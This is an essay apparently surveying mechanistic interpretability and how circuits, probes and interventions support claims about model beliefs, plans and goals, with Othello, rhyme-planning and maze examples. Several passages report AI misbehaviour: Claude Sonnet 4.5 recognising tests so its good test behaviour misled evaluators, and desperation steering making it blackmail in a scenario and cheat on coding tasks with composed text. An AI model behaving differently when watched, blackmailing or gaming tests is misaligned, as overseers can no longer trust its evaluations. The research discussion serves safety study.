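1. The model has to run. Given new inputs of the kind that the real system receives, it must produce the behaviour that we want to explain.
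2. Researchers may map the model to a brain only with the kind of mapping that they need between one animal's brain and another's.

The second condition is necessary because no two monkeys have identical brains. In higher visual areas, researchers usually predict a neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of neurons in another, such as 0.7 times one neuron's response plus 0.3 times another's. If weighted sums are needed to match two monkeys, they should also be allowed when matching a model to a monkey, but nothing more flexible should be.

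Cao and Yamins apply this to networks that engineers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Weighted sums of units in the later layers account for about half of the variation in the responses of neurons late in a monkey's visual pathway. Even another monkey would not be a perfect model, since the correlation between two monkeys is about 0.8, or 64 percent of the variation. The networks also predict the neurons better than idealised models that are given the correct category of each object. Those models can't work out the category from the pixels, so they can't run on an image alone.

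Other networks predict well but don't meet the conditions. A seven-layer network can closely imitate the electrical output of a detailed model of a single brain cell, but its layers don't correspond to anything in the cell. In principle, a network with one enormous hidden layer can imitate a deep network, but it has no series of stages to match the series of brain areas.

The Gabor model counts as mechanistic when it is used to explain how the visual cortex processes an image, because a bank of Gabor filters runs on any image and each filter corresponds to a neuron in the primary visual cortex. Chirimuuta counts the same model as non-mechanistic, but the two verdicts are compatible because Chirimuuta's concerns a different explanation, of why a single cell responds most strongly to a ripple. The parts in that explanation would be inside the cell or among its inputs, and the equation doesn't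 include them.

The first condition is too easy to meet when applied to artificial networks, because every network is a runnable model of itself. Cao and Yamins also require explanations to be intelligible, but they leave that topic to a companion paper. They doubt that brains have anything like the concise algorithms Marr hoped for.

If one network that adds modulo 113 uses only a circle with frequency 14 and another uses only frequency 35, no weighted sum of the first network's waves will produce the second's. Under the second condition, the two would therefore be different kinds of system if only weighted sums were allowed as mappings, although Nanda and colleagues say that such networks use the same algorithm. Cao and Yamins would allow a looser mapping if the population required it, but Sutter and colleagues showed that a loose enough mapping can match a network to almost any algorithm.

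Cao and Yamins give a good example of how a higher-level account can fail. Engineers describe a computer chip with logic gates, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1, although the chip's voltages vary continuously. Below a certain clock speed, the voltages behave enough like 0s and 1s for the description to hold. If the chip runs faster, its gates may give wrong answers, even though the program and the wiring are unchanged. The logic diagram explains the chip well at normal speeds, but it doesn't include the speed limit. To find the limit, an engineer has to study the voltages or run the chip until it fails.

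### Starting from the top

Some AI researchers think the study of neural networks should begin with their large-scale properties. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that networks are complex systems like the weather, with many parts that interact weakly and in complicated ways. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists rarely explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

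Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In a 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers used a different set of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders detected harmful intent in users' messages less effectively than a simple baseline. Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns "roughly non-existent". That was harsh even then, since the work on modular addition had produced a nearly complete explanation.

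They prefer representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues, including Hendrycks, introduced in 2023. To study honesty, for example, researchers run a model on pairs of prompts, one encouraging an honest answer and the other a dishonest one, and find the direction in which the activations differ. They can then measure a new activation along that direction, or add the direction to the activations to make the model more honest.

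Zou and colleagues borrowed a contrast between the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views of the brain from the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by specific neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. Circuit research resembles the Sherringtonian view, and representation engineering resembles the Hopfieldian view.

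The comparison with the weather is weaker than it looks. Physicists know why averages such as temperature and pressure are enough for most purposes, but researchers have no similar theory of which averages matter in a language model. Developers also retrain language models often, while the physics of the atmosphere stays the same.

Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that a short description of a model will leave out unusual situations, which are often where the risks are. This is a good point, but it also applies to their own approach, since a single direction for honesty is an even shorter description than most circuits. They also point out that a model often behaves much as before when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that organisation matters more than individual components. This may be true, but circuit research identified the heads in GPT-2 that take over when others are missing.

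Anthropic described in 2023 how a probe can find a direction for something the network hasn't yet computed. Suppose a layer contains separate features for snouts and fur, which together predict very accurately whether a picture shows a dog's head. A probe will then find a "dog detector" even if the network hasn't yet combined the two features. The probe will work on ordinary photographs, but it may also detect a dog in a picture of a pig next to a fur coat.

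An account based on directions may fail without warning if the network stops using a direction that still correlates with the behaviour. For instance, further training might teach a model a new way to be dishonest that hardly affects the old direction. Anthropic recommended circuits as a foundation for larger claims because researchers can check a claim about a small circuit rigorously. But such claims cover much less than the behaviour of a whole model, and Anthropic only hoped that researchers could break the larger claims down into smaller ones.

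This hope depends on models having inner processes that people can understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott call that an assumption, and supporters of circuit research partly agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a conjecture of this kind the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability needs it. The evidence so far varies with the ability studied. Llama's adder supports the conjecture much better than does its unreliable conversion of sums into months.

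### Useful or complete

Researchers who look inside networks also disagree about how much they need to understand. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now heads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), his team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems.

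Nanda had given some of the reasons in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calling probes a simple, boring technique that works and recommending a portfolio of methods. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying in that interview that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" because models are too messy. Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to provide the robust guarantees that some people want.

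Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and suggests testing them with causal scrubbing. In this test, researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the change shouldn't matter, and check whether the model still performs as well. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests anyone has thought of. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests, and Gao would measure progress by how strong a test their explanations can pass.

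Gao's main evidence of progress is the work on sparse networks, such as the one that closes quotation marks. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a plan to train a moderate-sized model that people can interpret completely. If it were as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, it might help to build a general theory of cognition. But sparse models are extremely expensive to train, so developers are unlikely ever to train their leading models this way. A complete explanation of a sparse model could be wrong about the model people use, because the two might do the same task by different methods, as Clock and Pizza networks do. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two models' mechanisms, and work on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones is still preliminary.

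The kind of complete explanation Gao wants might also not exist. A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether every small set of inputs might have its own mechanistic explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. In that case, researchers could correctly explain each set they had studied and still be wrong about the next one. Earlier findings about arithmetic make this a reasonable worry, since the attention connections that were sufficient for sums written in symbols were not sufficient for word problems.

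*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach, arguing that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a score. It warns that a tool that puts a model's activations into words can describe thoughts the model never had. Researchers can catch this with a proxy task only if they already know the right answer from another source. If the model's mechanism changes after the tool does well on the proxy, they cannot detect the change from the old score.

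Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives a real example of a higher-level account that went wrong. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model appeared perfectly aligned. "This model behaves well" fitted every result, much as the three-step procedure fitted every short sentence. But the model was much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests was poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

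Nanda counts Anthropic's study of this problem among the work that shaped the pragmatic approach. The study supports the view that researchers can learn something important about a model without understanding all of it. However, Anthropic's researchers had to suspect that the model recognised tests before they could look for signs that it did. A complete explanation of the model would not depend on guessing the problem in advance, but nobody has one for a model of that size.

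## When a circuit supports a claim about beliefs, plans or goals

People who worry about AI safety ask whether a model believes what it writes, whether it is planning something, and what it wants. One example is the worry that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised tests. A circuit diagram shows only heads, neurons and connections. To infer beliefs, plans or goals from it, researchers first need evidence that some internal state represents something, and then evidence about what the model does with that representation.

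### What it takes to represent something

Machine-learning researchers often call any set of activations a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for an internal state that stands for something and thereby helps to explain what a system gets right and wrong. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three conditions from their work:

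1. The state carries information about a property, such as whether a subject is plural.
2. The system uses that information to do its task.
3. The state can be wrong.

Harding pairs each condition with an experiment. For the first, researchers train a probe to read the property from the activations and test it on new inputs. A successful probe alone doesn't show that the network represents the property. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, we might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

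To test whether a model uses information, researchers remove that information, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse in the way they expected. In the invented agreement model, removing the plural signal after "The keys on the table" should make "is" and "are" about equally likely. If the model switched to "was" instead, the intervention probably damaged something else, such as information about tense. Harding therefore asks researchers to check that probes for other properties still give the same readings. Researchers can only approximately isolate the information they remove, because the same activations carry information about many properties.

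To test the third condition, researchers start from a mistake the model makes. Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and researchers suspect this is because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. They can alter the activations until the probes classify it as a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, the misclassification caused the mistake.

This condition matters because some kinds of information can't be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the condition out, arguing that we don't need it to decide whether a state is a representation. Even so, if correcting one state makes a mistake disappear, that is very good evidence of what the state stands for.

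Harding adds that if language models had no representations in this sense, there would be nothing to describe at Marr's algorithmic level.

### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, with no information about the board or rules.

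On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this accuracy, because another network trained without one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of the squares, not much better than linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

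They then tested whether the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. They altered its activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They repeated the change layer by layer because later layers partly undid it. On average, the network wrongly included or left out 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 when they didn't alter the activations. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, which can't have appeared in the training data.

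A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the representation is linear after all. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc on E6 is therefore "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so no single direction stands for "black" throughout the game. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated method.

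The nonlinear probe presumably computed the colours by combining who owns each disc with whose turn it is, which the network itself may never do. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser rules for matching an algorithm to a network may allow too many claims about what its states represent, and this is a mild example of that problem. Li and colleagues were right that the network uses the board, but their probe suggested the wrong description of it.

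The basic finding has held up well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board representations in seven language models they trained on Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

The interventions also show that the state can be wrong, since the network's moves follow the altered board and not the real game. In Harding's own test, researchers would instead find one of the rare positions where the network picks an illegal move, correct the board in its activations, and check whether it then picks a legal one. Mistaken boards do seem to arise naturally, at least briefly, because the network builds the board partly from local rules. One neuron becomes active if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it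 marks those squares as the opponent's. Sometimes one of them isn't the opponent's, and later layers have to correct the error.

The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can first read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. But altering the board representation still changes the late moves, which suggests that the network uses both this representation and simpler cues.

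Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello games rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, looked at how it labelled the rest, and repeated this with many labellings. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board, and often different labels to games that reach different boards. The Othello networks instead tended to give the same label to boards with the same legal next moves.

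This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because Harding's second condition applies to one task at a time. The network can represent the board to predict moves and make little use of that representation for anything else. But someone who believes that there is a black disc on E6 can use that belief to count the discs or describe the board. If the network's representation is much less usable for new tasks, it is at best a limited kind of belief.

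### From a concept to a belief

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) is willing to say that the Othello network has something like beliefs about the board. He wants researchers to recover such attitudes to propositions in AI systems generally. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. Believing it, wanting it to be true and supposing it for the sake of argument are different attitudes to it.

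Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging. A logging system would use the facts about a network's computation, and any relevant facts about its surroundings, to list the network's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Ideally, the log would also give the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

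A list of active features is far from enough to support a claim about a model's beliefs, plans or goals. Features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents killing humans or not killing them, so researchers also need to know how the concepts combine. Chalmers describes a first step by Feng and colleagues, who use probes to find the names and countries in a simple text and then match each name to its country. They can then recover a whole proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

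Researchers would still have to identify the model's attitude toward what it represents. A model that represents a group of people being refused loans may be representing this as a fact or as an outcome to bring about, and anyone checking the model for bias needs to know which. Some features may not stand for concepts at all. A feature that is active whenever a model flatters its user might only reflect a habit of flattering, since a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

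Chalmers thinks current methods suit beliefs better than goals. To train a probe, researchers need to know the right answer for each example. They can look up whether a statement is true, but they have no independent record of the model's goals.

Even for beliefs, the results can be inconsistent. After researchers edited the language model GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when they asked it to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower, whereas a person who held this belief could normally do both.

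Safety researchers need a workable idea of belief to detect lies, because a lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker doesn't believe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes early work that trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised poorly, and that a state counts as a belief only if it influences behaviour in the right way. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with better datasets and with interventions.

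Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements for a belief: accuracy, coherence, use, and uniformity across topics. They treat each as a matter of degree. This seems sensible, because we can then say that the Othello board scores well on accuracy and the edit to GPT-J scores badly on coherence, without deciding whether either is really a belief.

Deception is harder to identify because it also requires an intention to mislead. We could drop that requirement and count any model that persistently misleads its users as deceptive, but Williams and colleagues point out that the hope of detecting deception from a model's internals depends on the definition that includes intention.

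### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the model wrote the second line word by word and chose a rhyme only when it reached the end.

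When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit". When they also inserted a feature for "green", the model ended the line with "green", even though this doesn't rhyme. The words before the ending changed too, so that the sentence still made sense. Across 25 poems, the line ended in the inserted word about 70 percent of the time.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for a future rhyme in only about half of the poems it examined. In the rest, the model may have been improvising, or the method may have missed a plan.

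So the model represents a possible ending early and uses it to choose the words that lead there. But planning often also involves comparing options by their outcomes and choosing again if one fails. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, but the experiment didn't test whether the model compared the lines they would produce, or whether it would choose again if a line went wrong.

It is also unclear whether the early feature is an intention or an expectation. A language model learns to predict text, and a reader who knows the first line might also expect "rabbit". Researchers could test this by comparing the features' activity in poems the model is writing and poems it is reading in a user's message. If the features are equally active in both, "the model expects a rabbit" would describe them at least as well as "the model plans to write about one".

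Chess provides somewhat stronger evidence, since a good move depends on what the opponent will do next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, studies Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. Its network represents the best moves for later turns, and in certain positions these representations are crucial to its current move. This is closer to planning a journey, although a network could look ahead along one promising line without comparing it with many others.

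### Characters and emotions

Some researchers explain a model's behaviour by the character it is playing. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues had several open models play hundreds of characters and compared the activations. The characters differed mainly along a single direction, with the helpful assistant and similar roles at one end and more theatrical roles at the other. Some conversations gradually moved the models away from the assistant's end. When the researchers limited this movement, the models gave fewer harmful answers to users who tried to talk them into another role.

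Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) identified directions for various emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. Researchers found them by having the model write stories about characters with each emotion. Strengthening the direction for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario, and more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Strengthening the direction for calm had the opposite effect. Sometimes the model cheated more while its writing stayed composed, so someone who read only the text would have missed the cause.

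These are promising higher-level explanations, because one variable affects many kinds of behaviour and the researchers tested its effects by intervening on it. But the same emotion directions are active when the model writes about a desperate character in a story. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text, not the model's own state over time. Inferring that the model is desperate because a direction for desperation affects its behaviour is therefore much like inferring an attitude from a concept, and needs separate evidence.

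### Whether beliefs need matching parts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior reliably and in detail by assuming that it has them. He called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then working out what it ought to do. In his view, we can say that a system has a belief without finding that belief inside it.

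One of Dennett's examples was a remark that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark could be true, and useful to an opponent, even if no part of the program contains such a rule.

Chalmers prefers an approach the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1974, which is to work out people's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them, not only their behaviour. Lewis didn't think anyone could do this in practice. It is more realistic for a neural network, since researchers have nearly all the facts about its computation.

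Ordinary words for mental states may also bring in assumptions that hold only for people. When researchers say that GPT-J believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, we expect it to draw the obvious conclusions, and it doesn't. Chalmers accepts that terms such as "belief" may need refining for AI, but he doubts we can do without anything like them. A complete account of a network's arithmetic might predict every action and still be too long for anyone to follow. It would also miss patterns that a short statement about goals makes obvious.

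Two descriptions can predict a network's behaviour equally well until something changes, which is the main difficulty with relying on prediction. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, so "it wants the cheese" and "it wants to get to the corner" predicted much the same behaviour. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

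A deceptive model is a more worrying case of the same problem, because it behaves just as an honest one would during tests. Dennett could reply that the correct description is the one that also predicts what the model does in untested situations. That may well be the right account of having a goal, but developers have to decide whether to release a model before those situations arise, and the model's internal states may be the only evidence they can get in time.

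Internal evidence can't replace behavioural evidence either. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that claims about a model's attitudes and claims about its mechanisms both need behavioural evidence. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that researchers need to know what a model does, including how it fails, before they can look for the mechanisms that produce it.

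### What would count as evidence for a goal

Chalmers thinks even a thermostat has a goal in a very thin sense, and thermostats are simple enough to show what researchers should look for. Suppose the dial is at 70 degrees and the room is at 60. The burner is on, and an ablation would show that the room can't warm up without it. But the burner is only active while the thermostat pursues its goal. The dial is a much better candidate for the goal itself, because turning it to 65 changes the temperature the whole system works towards.

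Now suppose that an AI agent is trying to get a program to pass its tests, and that researchers have found a state in the network that might be this goal. They could run four experiments:

1. Change what the state stands for, for example from passing the tests to making the program faster. The agent should start taking steps that suit the new outcome, including steps that the researchers didn't insert.
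2. Block the agent's usual method. The same state should now lead to different actions that serve the same outcome.
3. Leave the state alone, but alter the agent's representation of the facts so that the tests seem to have passed already. The agent should stop.
4. Have the agent read about someone else who wants their program to pass its tests. If the state is just as active, it may stand only for the idea.

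The first three experiments follow from the principle that a system that wants something tends to do what it believes will bring it about, which Chalmers considers close to part of the meaning of "belief" and "desire". The rhyme feature does well in the first experiment because the model rewrote the line to suit the inserted word. Comparing the poems a model writes with those it reads would be a version of the fourth experiment.

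The maze network shows how easy it is to confuse the first experiment with the third. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (groups of units) that track where the cheese is, and by changing them they could partly control where the network went. They describe this as finding circuits for one of the network's goals. But the change may have affected only the network's representation of the cheese's location, much as holding a match to a thermostat's thermometer turns off the heating without moving the dial. Training a network to seek the cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others could help distinguish these possibilities. If the channels represent the cheese's location, changing them in a maze where the network avoids cheese should make it avoid the new location, but if they represent a destination, it should head there.
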